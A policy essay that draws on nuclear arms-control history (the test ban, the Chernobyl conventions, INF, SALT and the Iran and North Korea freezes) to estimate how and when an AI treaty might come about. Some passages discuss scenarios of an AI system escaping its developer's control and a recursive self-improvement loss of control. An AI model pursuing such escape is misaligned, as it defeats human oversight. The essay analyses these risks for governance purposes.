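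In the summer of 1958, experts from eight countries designed a monitoring network of 170 to 180 land stations and ten ships. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened formal talks in Geneva on 31 October 1958 and met almost continuously until January 1962. For most of that time, they observed an informal moratorium on testing. They could not agree on underground tests. An explosion in the open air spreads debris that other countries can collect, but a small one underground looks much like an earthquake on a seismograph. The American government wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, while the Soviet government suspected the inspectors would be spies.

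Part of this quarrel rested on a mistake. Soon after the talks opened, American officials announced that underground tests were harder to identify than the experts had thought, so a ban would need more inspections. According to Burr and Montford's collection of declassified documents, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), the US Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Soviet delegates rightly disputed the figures, but the Air Force's work was so secret that several years passed before a review found the error.

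A narrower ban that avoided the problem had been available since at least April 1959, when Eisenhower proposed ending only atmospheric tests and the Soviet government refused. On 27 August 1962 the American and British delegations in Geneva presented two complete drafts. One banned all tests and provided for an international commission, a permanent staff and a yearly quota of inspections. The other left out underground tests. The American delegate, Arthur Dean, told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that this second treaty would need no international verification machinery and would not take long to negotiate (*Final Verbatim Record of the Twenty-Fourth Meeting*, 1962). The Soviet delegate rejected both drafts the same day, according to a Reuters report (*Russia Rejects Western Test Ban Proposals*, Papers Past). The missile crisis began seven weeks later.

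### Three inspections or seven

When the crisis ended on 28 October, Kennedy suggested to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that they give priority to a test ban "as we step back from danger". On 19 December Khrushchev wrote that the end of the crisis should make it possible to settle this "far simpler question". He had dropped the idea of inspections altogether a year earlier, but now offered two or three a year because he believed Dean had told a Soviet minister that two to four would be enough.

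In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) replied that the only number Dean had mentioned was eight to ten inspections, already a concession from the earlier American demand for twelve to twenty. Khrushchev answered in January that he thought inspections unnecessary and had offered them only to get an agreement. By 16 March the Soviets were offering three and the Americans were asking for seven. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, called this considerable progress but still saw a deadlock, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian in its *Editorial Note* on his letter to Kennedy. Kennedy was willing to consider six inspections or even five. Khrushchev responded coolly to a new Western offer in April, and Kennedy told reporters that he was not "overly sanguine", according to Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*.

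The two men were only four visits a year apart, but they also disagreed about how large an area the inspectors could search and who would be on the teams. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. His fear had some basis, because Eisenhower had valued inspections partly as a way to get observers into a closed country. Six months after the crisis, a treaty banning all tests was hardly closer than it had been before.

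### The hotline

A smaller agreement, on faster communication between the two governments' leaders, went better. Both governments had proposed this before the crisis, the United States in April 1962 and the Soviet Union in July, but each had included it in a plan for general disarmament that the other would not accept. On 12 December 1962 the United States proposed it as a separate measure. The two sides signed the resulting *Memorandum of Understanding* on 20 June 1963, and it took effect that day.

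The memorandum set up what became known as the hotline. It consisted of teleprinters linked by a cable circuit through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. The crisis made the need for the line obvious and gave both governments a reason to take a useful item out of a stalled package. The United States used the line during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967 to prevent the Soviet government from misreading the movements of the American fleet.

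### Leaders against their own officials

Negotiations on a full test ban were still deadlocked on 10 June 1963, when Kennedy announced in a speech at American University that senior American, British and Soviet representatives would meet in Moscow. He also promised that the United States would not be the first to resume tests in the atmosphere. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, a staff account of those weeks, says that few people in the American government knew of either decision beforehand. The Moscow talks seem to have grown out of Kennedy's private exchanges with Khrushchev and Macmillan.

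Many officials would probably have objected if Kennedy had consulted them. In April the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the American armed services, had argued that only a vigorous programme of tests in every environment could keep the country ahead. When senior officials met three days after the speech to decide what to negotiate in Moscow, the Defense Department preferred a pact against the spread of nuclear weapons, partly as a way to drop the full test ban. Others doubted that a partial ban would achieve much. Averell Harriman, who was to lead the delegation, was not optimistic either.

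The leaders also kept quiet about signs that the Soviet Union was secretly carrying out small tests in the atmosphere. Kennedy reported these signs in *Message from President Kennedy to Macmillan, June 21*. In *Message from Macmillan to President Kennedy, June 22*, Macmillan hoped to avoid even a mild public statement so close to the meeting. The evidence was uncertain, but a government that wanted an excuse to cancel the talks could have used it.

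On 2 July Khrushchev publicly offered to ban tests everywhere except underground. When the Moscow talks opened on 15 July, he withdrew his offer of two or three inspections. Harriman and the British representative, Lord Hailsham, saw no point in arguing and said their governments preferred a full ban but would accept a partial one without inspections as a first step, according to the Office of the Historian. In one meeting, the three governments set aside a nearly five-year dispute over inspections by leaving underground tests out of the treaty.

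The small number of parties also helped. Three delegations took part, but there were effectively only two parties, because Hailsham had instructions to accept any three-environment ban that the Americans and Soviets agreed on, according to the notes to Harriman's *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom to the Department of State* (1963). Khrushchev agreed that France could join later and did not insist on the non-aggression pact he had wanted between the two alliances. The negotiators initialled the text on 25 July, and their foreign ministers signed it on 5 August.

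The Senate would not accept the treaty without the support of the officials Kennedy had bypassed. The Joint Chiefs gave theirs in return for promises about further testing and better monitoring. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19, and it entered into force on 10 October.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty was signed three weeks after the Moscow talks opened and a little over nine months after the Cuban missile crisis ended. But it was also signed more than eleven months after the Western draft that Harriman took to Moscow, four years and nine months after the Geneva talks opened, and over eight years after the first Soviet proposal. An estimate of how long a similar AI agreement would take, starting from nothing, should use the time from either the Geneva talks or the first Soviet proposal.

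### How much the missile crisis explains

The West had been offering a partial ban since 1959, so the main question is why Khrushchev accepted one in 1963. Burr and Montford say that the dangers of the crisis increased both sides' interest in a test ban. Those who dealt with the Soviet leaders that July put more weight on China, which was quarrelling with Moscow and preparing its first nuclear test. Harriman reported that Khrushchev's first concern was to isolate the Chinese as the only people refusing to cooperate on a subject that mattered greatly to poorer countries. *Memorandum from Barnett to Sullivan, July 30* records that Duncan Wilson, a British official involved in the talks, saw Soviet motives as equal parts anxiety about China, desire to save money and genuine wish for better relations with the West.

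These motives are hard to separate from the crisis. Chinese leaders had accused Khrushchev of giving in over Cuba, which made their quarrel with him worse, and the fear of war that October made better relations with the United States more attractive. The crisis probably made the treaty come sooner, perhaps much sooner. But it can't have been enough on its own, because Khrushchev refused for eight months afterwards to consider the treaty he eventually signed.

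### Chernobyl: two conventions in five months, one in eight years

When the Chernobyl reactor exploded, the Soviet authorities said nothing in public until 28 April, after monitoring stations in Sweden had detected the fallout. Neighbouring countries had lost two days in which they could have warned people and checked food. Both sides of the Cold War then made the same simple demand, that countries report nuclear accidents promptly. The leaders of the main Western economies called for a convention on reporting at their Tokyo summit in early May, and Mikhail Gorbachev proposed an international system of prompt warning in a televised speech on 14 May.

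Experts met at the IAEA in Vienna on 21 July and finished drafts of both conventions on 15 August. A special session of the agency's General Conference adopted them on 26 September. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a state to report an accident if radioactive material may cross a border and endanger people elsewhere. The Convention on Assistance sets out how states can request and offer help. The notification convention needed the consent of only three states to enter into force, which it did on 27 October.

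The drafters built on guidelines that the IAEA had published in the years after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power plant. The guidelines covered emergency assistance and sharing information about radioactive releases, but had no legal force. In 1986 governments took one summer to turn much of this advice into obligations, which they had avoided doing since 1979.

The same accident also raised the harder question of how to make reactors safe. For years governments relied on the IAEA's voluntary standards, since most regarded the safety of their power plants as their own business. A conference in 1991 called for a binding agreement, while the opening of Eastern Europe was drawing attention to the condition of Soviet-designed reactors. Experts began drafting the next year. Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, and it opened for signature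 that September. It sets general duties, such as having an independent regulator, and its members review one another's reports every three years. It contains no detailed technical standards and no inspections.

| Agreement | Time from shock to signature | What existed before the shock | Who checks compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | 8 months | Proposals by both sides | Nobody needs to |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 9 months | A complete draft and nearly four years of formal talks | Each state, by its own means of detection |
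| Chernobyl conventions | 5 months | IAEA guidelines | Mostly neighbouring states, with their own monitors |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | 8 years 5 months | Voluntary IAEA standards | Members, by reading reports |

The nuclear safety convention was slow mainly because governments did not start drafting it until about six years after the Chernobyl accident. They then finished it in about two years. By the time drafting began, Chernobyl was no longer news, and new worry about Eastern European reactors probably did more than the accident to get governments to negotiate. None of the four agreements in the table provides for on-site inspections.

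### Shocks that led nowhere

These cases are well known because treaties followed them, but a crisis can also set a treaty back. By the spring of 1960, in the same test-ban talks, the three governments had agreed on the outline of a treaty that would ban all tests except small underground ones, which they would suspend for a time. Only the number of inspections and the length of the suspension remained for their leaders to settle at a summit in Paris. Preparation had gone further than it would in October 1962. On 1 May, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, which ended the chance of an agreement at the summit.

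The Berlin crisis of 1961 also set back the test ban talks. Khrushchev again tied the test ban to general disarmament in June, and Soviet testing resumed that September as the dispute over the city grew. In 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, citing Western support for Ukraine. Wasil and colleagues note that Russia was still refusing further talks for that reason in 2024. The war raised fears of nuclear weapons in Europe but made both governments less willing to discuss them.

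Accidents can also fail to produce a treaty. Three Mile Island led only to guidelines. After the disaster at Japan's Fukushima plant in 2011, Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require members to upgrade old reactors where they reasonably could. Some governments, including those of the United States and Russia, resisted, and in February 2015 the members adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

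Whether a crisis led quickly to a treaty seems to have depended partly on whom leaders could blame. The U-2 flight was a hostile act by one government against the other, and Eisenhower refused to apologise for it. The missile crisis also began with a hostile act, but it ended in a compromise that both leaders could defend at home. The Soviet Union was plainly at fault for its silence about Chernobyl, but Gorbachev backed the remedy, and no Western government had to admit anything. This explanation fits the cases, but it is a guess, because there are so few of them and other conditions changed as well.

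### What an AI incident would probably produce

Based on this record, a serious AI incident would most likely lead to a duty to report such incidents, a dedicated communication line between governments, or both. If officials had the text ready, governments could sign within about five to nine months. A rule that states must warn one another when an AI system has escaped its developer's control would closely resemble the 1986 notification convention, but violations would be harder to detect. Sweden could detect Soviet fallout without Soviet help, whereas a government might never learn about a foreign AI failure that did its damage inside one company.

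A narrow ban is also possible if outsiders can see breaches. The closest AI equivalent to an atmospheric nuclear test may be the public release of a model, because anyone can then use it and measure what it can do. Governments could agree, for instance, not to let companies release models that give substantial help in making biological weapons. Such a ban would share the main fault of the 1963 treaty. Burr and Montford consider that treaty a public health success because it ended atmospheric testing by the three countries that signed it, but they add that it contributed to the arms race by making underground tests routine. A ban on releases could likewise protect the public from the most visible danger while companies kept training more capable models for their own use.

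A cap on frontier training is closer to the treaty that Kennedy and Khrushchev failed to get. Wasil and colleagues expect states to accept transparency in proportion to the risks they perceive. If so, a frightening incident should make states more willing to admit inspectors. But in their letters of 1962–63, Kennedy and Khrushchev could not close a gap of four inspections a year, although they had just faced nuclear war. The crisis may even have made inspectors seem more dangerous to the Soviet government, which relied on secrecy to hide its weakness. An American or Chinese government that feared its rival was ahead in AI could feel the same about inspectors in its data centres.

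After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had come close to building a nuclear weapon while the IAEA was checking its declared sites. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues that this failure drove governments to strengthen inspections greatly. He advises states to set up a limited verification system for AI early and extend its powers quickly when there is political will. This fits what happened in 1963 and 1986, when governments used what they already had. But "quickly" may be optimistic, because the IAEA already had inspectors, a budget and decades of experience in 1991, and its board still did not approve the stronger inspection agreement until 1997.

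## Ripe moments: when rivals decide to settle

In 1963 Khrushchev accepted much the same partial test ban that his government had refused in 1959, so better terms can't explain why he changed his mind. The best-known theory of when rivals settle comes from I. William Zartman, a political scientist who works mainly on how wars end. Zartman (2000) argues in *Ripeness* that rivals settle once their ways of winning without an agreement have failed, and that they then often accept proposals that had long been available.

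Zartman uses the term "ripe moment" for a time when rivals are ready to negotiate. Each side must believe that it is in a mutually hurting stalemate, a deadlock that hurts it badly and that it can't break by escalating. The two sides need not suffer equally or for the same reasons. Each must also sense a way out, meaning that it believes a negotiated solution is possible and the other side is willing to look for one, even if it has no particular plan. A recent or narrowly avoided catastrophe makes the deadlock feel more urgent, but Zartman doesn't consider it essential.

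One of his examples is the civil war in El Salvador, where the guerrillas launched their largest offensive in November 1989 and got into the capital but could not overthrow the government. They learned that the population would not rise up to support them, and the country's elite learned that the army could not protect its members. Álvaro de Soto, the UN mediator, said real negotiations became possible with that offensive.

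A hurting stalemate exists when the leaders believe they are in one, even if the evidence is flimsy. If they don't see the deadlock, there is no hurting stalemate, however obvious it is to outsiders. The cost of waiting in Fearon's model is likewise the leaders' own estimate, and it can change suddenly when an offensive fails or a new leader takes over.

Zartman claims only that serious talks can't begin without a ripe moment. Leaders may fail to notice one, and it doesn't guarantee agreement. In *Negotiation and Conflict Management*, Zartman (2007) writes that the stalemate pushes the parties into negotiations. The pressure has to last while they talk, and they also need the prospect of a settlement that both find attractive. Without that prospect, he expects at most an unstable truce, and he gives the 1994 ceasefire in Nagorno-Karabakh as an example.

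The psychologist Dean Pruitt reworked the theory to look at each side separately. In *Whither Ripeness Theory?*, Pruitt (2005) says that a party's readiness to negotiate depends on how much it wants to end the conflict and how optimistic it is that talks will succeed. Readiness is a matter of degree, and it can differ between the two sides and among factions within a country. Pruitt considers a conflict ripe to the extent that a broad coalition on both sides is ready, and that coalition must be broader when the hardliners are better organised.

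### Objections to the theory

Several critics call the theory circular, because analysts tend to decide that a moment was ripe after the talks have succeeded. Zartman answers that researchers can look for ripeness without knowing the outcome, in casualty figures, costs, and leaders' remarks about pain and whether the other side will deal. But he admits that nobody can predict when a ripe moment will come, and Pruitt concedes that his version of the theory explains past settlements better than it predicts new ones. Experienced diplomats also disagree about whether a ripe moment has arrived. James Baker, the American secretary of state, visited Belgrade in June 1991 and saw no chance of serious talks on Yugoslavia's future. Richard Holbrooke, who later negotiated the peace in Bosnia, called this a crucial misreading.

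Pain can also make a government more stubborn. During the hostage crisis that began in 1979, the American government expected pressure to make Iran negotiate. In one interpretation Zartman reports, Iran's leaders took the pressure as proof that the United States had not repented, which justified holding out. Zartman doesn't know what makes a government stop trying to break the deadlock and start looking for a deal, so the theory doesn't explain the step that matters most for timing.

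An attractive offer can also backfire. *The Hurting Way Out* (Görzig and Hofmann, 2016) finds that when one side receives a generous way out, its factions don't all reach a hurting stalemate at the same time.

The objection most relevant to AI is that the theory comes from wars. In a war, leaders can see the harm of deadlock in deaths and lost territory. An arms race costs money and risks disaster, and leaders can ignore a risk for a long time. Zartman draws the grim conclusion that rivals may have to escalate a conflict before they can settle it. He thinks this makes early, preventive diplomacy unpromising.

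### The intermediate-range missile talks

The negotiation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is one of the better tests of the theory in arms control, because the United States and the Soviet Union attempted it twice. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could hit most of Western Europe. In December 1979 NATO decided that the United States would seek talks on limiting such missiles. NATO would meanwhile prepare to station 572 new missiles in five European countries from late 1983, unless the talks made that unnecessary. They included 108 Pershing IIs, which Soviet officials said could reach Moscow from West Germany.

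Formal talks opened in Geneva on 30 November 1981. President Reagan had just offered to cancel the American missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all of its own. Most analysts thought this "zero option" had no chance. Bohlen, Burns and colleagues (2012) say in *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces*, a Brookings Institution history, that some of its American supporters seemed to back it for that reason. The Soviet proposal counted British and French weapons on the American side, which would have left no room for the new missiles.

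A writer in The Foreign Service Journal (2012) called these first talks "ritualized time-fillers". Soviet leaders were counting on protests and elections in the host countries to stop the deployment without any Soviet concessions. In mid-1982 the two chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, privately worked out a compromise during what became known as the "walk in the woods". It would have allowed each side 75 launchers in Europe and required the United States to give up the Pershing II. The compromise found no support in Moscow, and the Pentagon opposed it. On 23 November 1983, as the first Pershing IIs arrived in West Germany, the Soviet delegation walked out.

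So far the theory fits. The reasoning is not circular, because there is evidence, apart from the failure of the talks, that one side hoped to win without them. The walkout also fits the objection that pain hardens positions, at least at first. There were no talks on these missiles in 1984, while the deployments went on and the protest movements lost strength. By the end of the year, Soviet officials were quietly telling Washington that they were ready to resume. In January 1985 the foreign ministers agreed on new talks, which began on 12 March, according to the *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1987) by ACDA, the American arms control agency.

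Mikhail Gorbachev had become the Soviet leader only the day before the talks resumed, so he can't be the reason they did. The deployment probably is, perhaps together with Reagan's re-election, which meant waiting four more years for a different president.

Gorbachev had more to do with what happened next. He wanted better relations with the West so that he could reform the Soviet economy. Soviet negotiators at first repeated most of their old positions, but in October 1985 Gorbachev dropped the demand to count British and French weapons. A year later, at the Reykjavik summit, he offered to remove all the missiles in this class from Europe, with each side keeping 100 warheads elsewhere. In February 1987 the Soviet government agreed to separate these missiles from the disputes over strategic arms and missile defence, according to a chronology by the U.S. Department of Defense. In July Gorbachev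 gave up the remaining missiles.

Bohlen and colleagues suspect the outcome would have been very different under either of Gorbachev's two predecessors, but they also find it hard to believe that he would have made these concessions without American missiles in Europe. The two explanations are compatible. Zartman cites a study of the Rhodesian peace talks in which Stephen Stedman noted that a new leader may see a stalemate where the previous one, in the same circumstances, did not. The missile deployment blocked the Soviet Union's easier way of winning, and Gorbachev was willing to recognise that. With only one case, nobody can say how long an older leader would have taken to reach the same conclusion.

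The stalemate was less clearly mutual. The treaty came close to what NATO had asked for at the start, and the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under it while the United States destroyed 846. The United States had also felt some pressure early on, because Nitze feared that NATO would not hold together without a deal. But that pressure eased after the deployment, just when Soviet difficulties were greatest. Pruitt's version describes this better than Zartman's. The Soviet Union wanted to be rid of the Pershing IIs, Reagan in his second term wanted to reduce nuclear weapons, and each had become more hopeful about dealing with the other. Both leaders also had to overrule opponents at home.

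The INF Treaty took six years to negotiate from the first formal session, or two years and nine months from the resumption of talks in 1985. Neither figure includes the two years between NATO's decision and the opening of talks. In September 1987 the two governments set a deadline, and their negotiators then worked almost around the clock for two months to finish the text, including a long inspection protocol. Reagan and Gorbachev signed it on 8 December. The most useful lesson for estimating how long an AI treaty would take is that the negotiations were fairly short once both sides became serious, while the time before that depended on elections, missile production and the deaths of Soviet leaders.

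### Whether the AI race is already a stalemate

On the public evidence, neither the United States nor China seems to feel stuck. American politicians often say they fear losing, but their answer is to go faster. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Zartman expects governments to respond to pressure this way at first, and doing so doesn't bring them closer to negotiating.

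Chinese leaders say less in public about how they think the race is going. But they have reason to believe they can keep up, which gives them a reason to wait. In the 2025 essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, the AI policy researchers Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind, much as Scher and colleagues did, and thought it could probably steal American models.

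The way out is not very clear either. The two governments announced a dialogue on AI after their summit in September 2026, and they could use it to look for a settlement, but each would still need to believe that the other would keep to one. Wildeford and Delaney expect checking compliance with an agreed slowdown to be difficult, and low trust to make it harder.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) disagree that either country could still win the race. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's project before it produced a superintelligence that could dominate everyone else, by cyberattack if possible and by striking data centres if necessary. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to prevent nuclear war. They expected the standoff to bring some stability without lengthy treaty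 negotiations, though they didn't mean it to last indefinitely.

A second argument for a stalemate is that the country that wins the AI race might be harmed too. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, focus on an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors with hardly any human involvement. They think this is the most plausible way for one country to take a decisive lead, and also a plausible way for everyone to lose control. That would make it the kind of approaching catastrophe that Zartman says can push rivals into talks.

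Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work. Wildeford and Delaney see no obvious point at which a rival would strike, because AI improves gradually, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that countries can reliably tell how advanced their rivals' AI is. Wildeford and Delaney add that the threat may not be believable, because the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

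*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) may make the best of these criticisms. A country loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is sabotaged. If the two outcomes are about equally bad, a government might as well continue and hope that the attack never comes or doesn't work.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a government that presses on would have to spend heavily on protecting its projects, which would slow them down. They add that the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily, and that a threat can work without an exact red line. For example, rivals have not taken down the American power grid, although nobody knows exactly what the response would be. These are fair answers to the claim that deterrence must fail, but they don't show that a hurting stalemate exists, because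 sabotage can create one only if leaders believe that it will happen and would succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that governments do not yet widely regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, and they expect attitudes to change as officials grasp the stakes. So even on their account, the ripe moment had not yet come when they wrote in 2025.

Even if MAIM worked, it might not hurry a treaty. Zartman discusses deadlocks that both sides can live with, and the superpowers lived with nuclear deterrence for years before they first limited their strategic missiles in 1972. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence would lead governments towards verification and enforceable agreements, but it could also make the situation tolerable enough that they put off difficult bargaining. A pause in AI development might have the same effect. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) concludes that deterrence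 would slow AI progress without stopping it permanently, and warns that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattack, the threat would rest on missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

The INF case suggests that a government could also create a stalemate by announcing a build-up well in advance, stating what it would accept in exchange for cancelling it, and negotiating in the meantime. America's lead in advanced chips would probably be harder to trade away than the Pershing II, though some American officials might see the two as equivalent. NATO was prepared to give up its missiles for the right deal, and both superpowers could do without this class of weapon because they kept their long-range nuclear forces. The American companies building data centres expect to earn money from them for years, and industry lobbyists already argue that regulation would help China win.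 In Pruitt's terms, the hardliners are well organised, so a deal would need an unusually broad coalition behind it.

Missiles could also sit in Europe for years during negotiations without becoming more dangerous by themselves. An AI build-up meant to get a rival to negotiate would produce more capable systems during the talks, and if those took as long as they did in the 1980s, the two countries might reach the recursion that Hendrycks and Khoja fear before they had an agreement.

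## Interim freezes as bridges to fuller treaties

Governments have sometimes agreed to stop a dangerous build-up first and negotiate the rest afterwards. The United States and the Soviet Union froze their strategic missile launchers in 1972, North Korea froze its plutonium production in 1994, and Iran froze much of its nuclear programme in 2013. In each case the negotiators wanted the freeze to lead to a fuller settlement, but only the Iranian freeze did so within two years.

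| | SALT I Interim Agreement | Agreed Framework | Joint Plan of Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties and date | United States and Soviet Union, May 1972 | United States and North Korea, October 1994 | Six powers and Iran, November 2013 |
| Frozen | Missile launchers | Plutonium production | Higher enrichment of uranium, number of centrifuges, work on one reactor |
| Outside the freeze | Warheads per missile, bombers | Uranium enrichment, missiles | Low enrichment, research |
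| Checked by | Each side's satellites | IAEA inspectors and cameras | Daily IAEA access |
| Term | Five years | None | Six months, renewable |
| What followed | SALT II after seven years, never ratified | Collapse after eight years | Full agreement after 20 months |

The freezes were not always quick to negotiate. The 1972 agreement took thirty months of talks, although those talks also produced a treaty limiting missile defences. North Korea signed sixteen months after its first joint statement with the United States. The Iranian freeze took three rounds of talks in the autumn of 2013, but American and Iranian officials had been meeting secretly for months, and ten years of earlier diplomacy had failed.

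### Launchers without warheads

Under the *Interim Agreement* (1972), neither superpower could start building fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972, though each could finish those already under construction. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, this held the United States to 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union to 1,618. Each side could add launchers on submarines, up to a ceiling, if it retired older ones. The two governments monitored each other by satellite and promised not to hide anything from this monitoring. They also agreed to observe the freeze from the day they signed it, four months before it entered into force.

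The SALT I agreements set no limit on how many warheads a missile could carry. *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia article, traces this partly to a delay. The talks were due to open in the autumn of 1968 but began a year later, and by then the United States had successfully tested missiles whose warheads could each hit a different target. It was about five years ahead of the Soviet Union, and the two sides could not agree on a ban. According to *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), written for American officials at the Moscow summit, the United States wanted to restrict testing and deployment. The Soviet Union wanted to restrict production and deployment but would not accept the on-site inspections needed to check production. The notes projected that the new warheads would raise the number on America's Minuteman missiles from about 1,100 to 2,100 without any new silos.

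Negotiations on a permanent replacement, SALT II, opened in November 1972. Two years later, in Vladivostok, President Ford and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed to limit each side to 2,400 missiles and bombers. Disputes over American cruise missiles and a Soviet bomber called the Backfire then held up the treaty. In March 1977 the Carter administration offered a choice between much deeper cuts and a simpler treaty that left those two weapons for SALT III. The Soviet government rejected both as inconsistent with the Vladivostok agreement, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

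The interim agreement expired that October with no replacement. Both governments said they would keep observing it, and they signed SALT II on 18 June 1979. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, the United States did not ratify the treaty, but both sides promised to respect its limits. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, the United States abandoned that promise in 1986. For about nine of the fourteen years from 1972 to 1986, the superpowers limited their launchers under an expired agreement or an unratified one, while the number of warheads kept growing.

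### Plutonium without uranium

In 1994 North Korea had a small reactor at Yongbyon, two much larger ones under construction, and 8,000 spent fuel rods from which it could extract enough plutonium for several bombs. Under the *Agreed Framework* (1994), it had one month to freeze the reactors and related plants. In return, the United States would organise a group of countries to build modern reactors less suited to making bomb material, with a target date of 2003. Until the first one was ready, North Korea would receive up to 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year. From November 1994, IAEA inspectors stayed at the site continuously to monitor the freeze.

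The American negotiators accepted later inspections to get an early freeze. In *Seven Lessons for Dealing With Today's North Korea Nuclear Crisis*, Joel Wit, Daniel Poneman and Robert Gallucci, who all worked on the talks, recall that President Clinton had to choose between early limits on plutonium production and early special inspections, which would have shown how much plutonium North Korea had already made. He chose the limits. Full inspections would wait until much of the reactor project was complete, and North Korea would not have to finish dismantling the old plants until the whole project was done.

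The freeze worked as designed. Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist on nuclear proliferation, defends it in 38 North's *Revisiting the Agreed Framework* (2015). He cites a CIA estimate that the two unfinished reactors could eventually have made about 275 kilograms of plutonium a year, compared with about 6 from the small reactor. He concludes that North Korea largely kept its plutonium commitments for eight years.

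But the fuller settlement depended on building the reactors, and the US Congress's control of the money delayed their construction and made the oil deliveries irregular. According to the IAEA, North Korea said in November 2001 that the delays were its main reason for not promptly accepting the agency's proposals for checking its past activities. By then it was also working secretly on uranium enrichment, which offered a second route to a bomb outside the frozen sites.

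In 2002 American intelligence found that this programme was much further along than it had thought, and the Bush administration suspended its side of the deal. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, later called the discovery "the hammer I had been looking for". That December North Korean officials removed the agency's seals, turned its cameras to the wall and expelled the inspectors. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

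Lewis thinks the United States should have kept the plutonium freeze and negotiated a second agreement on uranium. Events support him, since ending the freeze gave North Korea access to its plutonium again and did not stop the enrichment. In 2007 the Bush administration itself negotiated another shutdown of the same reactor. But Lewis suspects that a Democratic president might also have let the agreement collapse. After eight years without a settlement, a freeze is hard to defend at home once the other side is caught cheating.

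### Six months at a time

The six powers that negotiated with Iran were Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States. Under the freeze, which the Arms Control Association's *Text of the Joint Plan of Action* reproduces in full, Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5%. It diluted half of its gas enriched to 20%, a level from which it could reach bomb material fairly quickly, and turned the rest into reactor fuel material. It would not install more centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, or bring its unfinished reactor at Arak into use. Iran could go on enriching to 5%, but it would convert the new material into an oxide, which it could not feed straight back into the centrifuges.

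IAEA inspectors could visit the two enrichment plants every day. The powers suspended their sanctions on Iran's petrochemicals, gold trade and car industry, released some of its oil revenue held abroad, and stopped pressing its remaining oil customers to buy less. The most damaging sanctions, on oil and banking, stayed largely in place.

The freeze lasted six months and could continue only if everyone agreed. Its negotiators also outlined a final agreement, which they hoped to start carrying out within a year. Iran would keep a limited enrichment programme under close inspection, and the powers would lift all their nuclear-related sanctions.

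They missed that target. The freeze took effect only on 20 January 2014, after two months of talks on technical details, and the governments extended it several times. They reached the full agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, on 14 July 2015. Iran accepted limits on enrichment, most of which would last ten or fifteen years. Like the freeze, the agreement was a political commitment, not a treaty, so the US Senate did not have to approve it. That saved time but made the agreement easier to leave. The United States withdrew in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

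### What the Iranian freeze did differently

Early inspection can't explain why the Iranian freeze led to a settlement and the North Korean one did not, because North Korea had inspectors and cameras at its reactors within weeks. Inspection probably still mattered because it let the American government know that the frozen plants were idle, which gave it less reason to walk out. In 1998, leaked suspicions about an underground site at Kumchang-ri, outside the inspected area, weakened the agreement even though American inspectors later found nothing there resembling a reactor.

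The interim deals with Iran and North Korea both named a goal, but Iran's was close enough for the leaders who chose it to reach. North Korea had promised to dismantle its plants, but the target date for the new reactors in its 1994 deal fell in the next US president's term at the earliest. The SALT negotiators had five years and a promise to seek "more complete measures", which left almost everything open. The list of terms in Iran's interim deal had already settled that Iran could enrich uranium within limits, which had been one of the main obstacles to a deal.

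The short term and the small rewards probably did more. At each renewal, every government had to decide whether the talks were making progress. Iran still could not sell most of its oil freely, so it had a strong reason to finish, and the powers could quickly restore the suspended sanctions if it cheated. North Korea's rewards were a yearly delivery of oil and two nuclear reactors. The Americans could not take back the oil, and the reactors were worth nothing until they were complete. The short term may also have made the freeze easier to agree on, as Bearce and colleagues' work on expiry dates suggests.

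In 1972 the United States tried to create some pressure by warning that it might withdraw from the treaty on missile defences if there was no fuller treaty within five years. Five years passed without one, and the United States stayed in. It valued the missile defence treaty too much to carry out the threat, and the Soviet government could see that.

These conclusions rest on three cases, and Iran differed from the others in more than the design of its freeze. Iranians had elected Hassan Rouhani president in June 2013, partly on his promise to get the sanctions eased. His government wanted a deal badly enough that it might have reached a final agreement even under a less careful freeze.

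### Whether a freeze locks in an advantage

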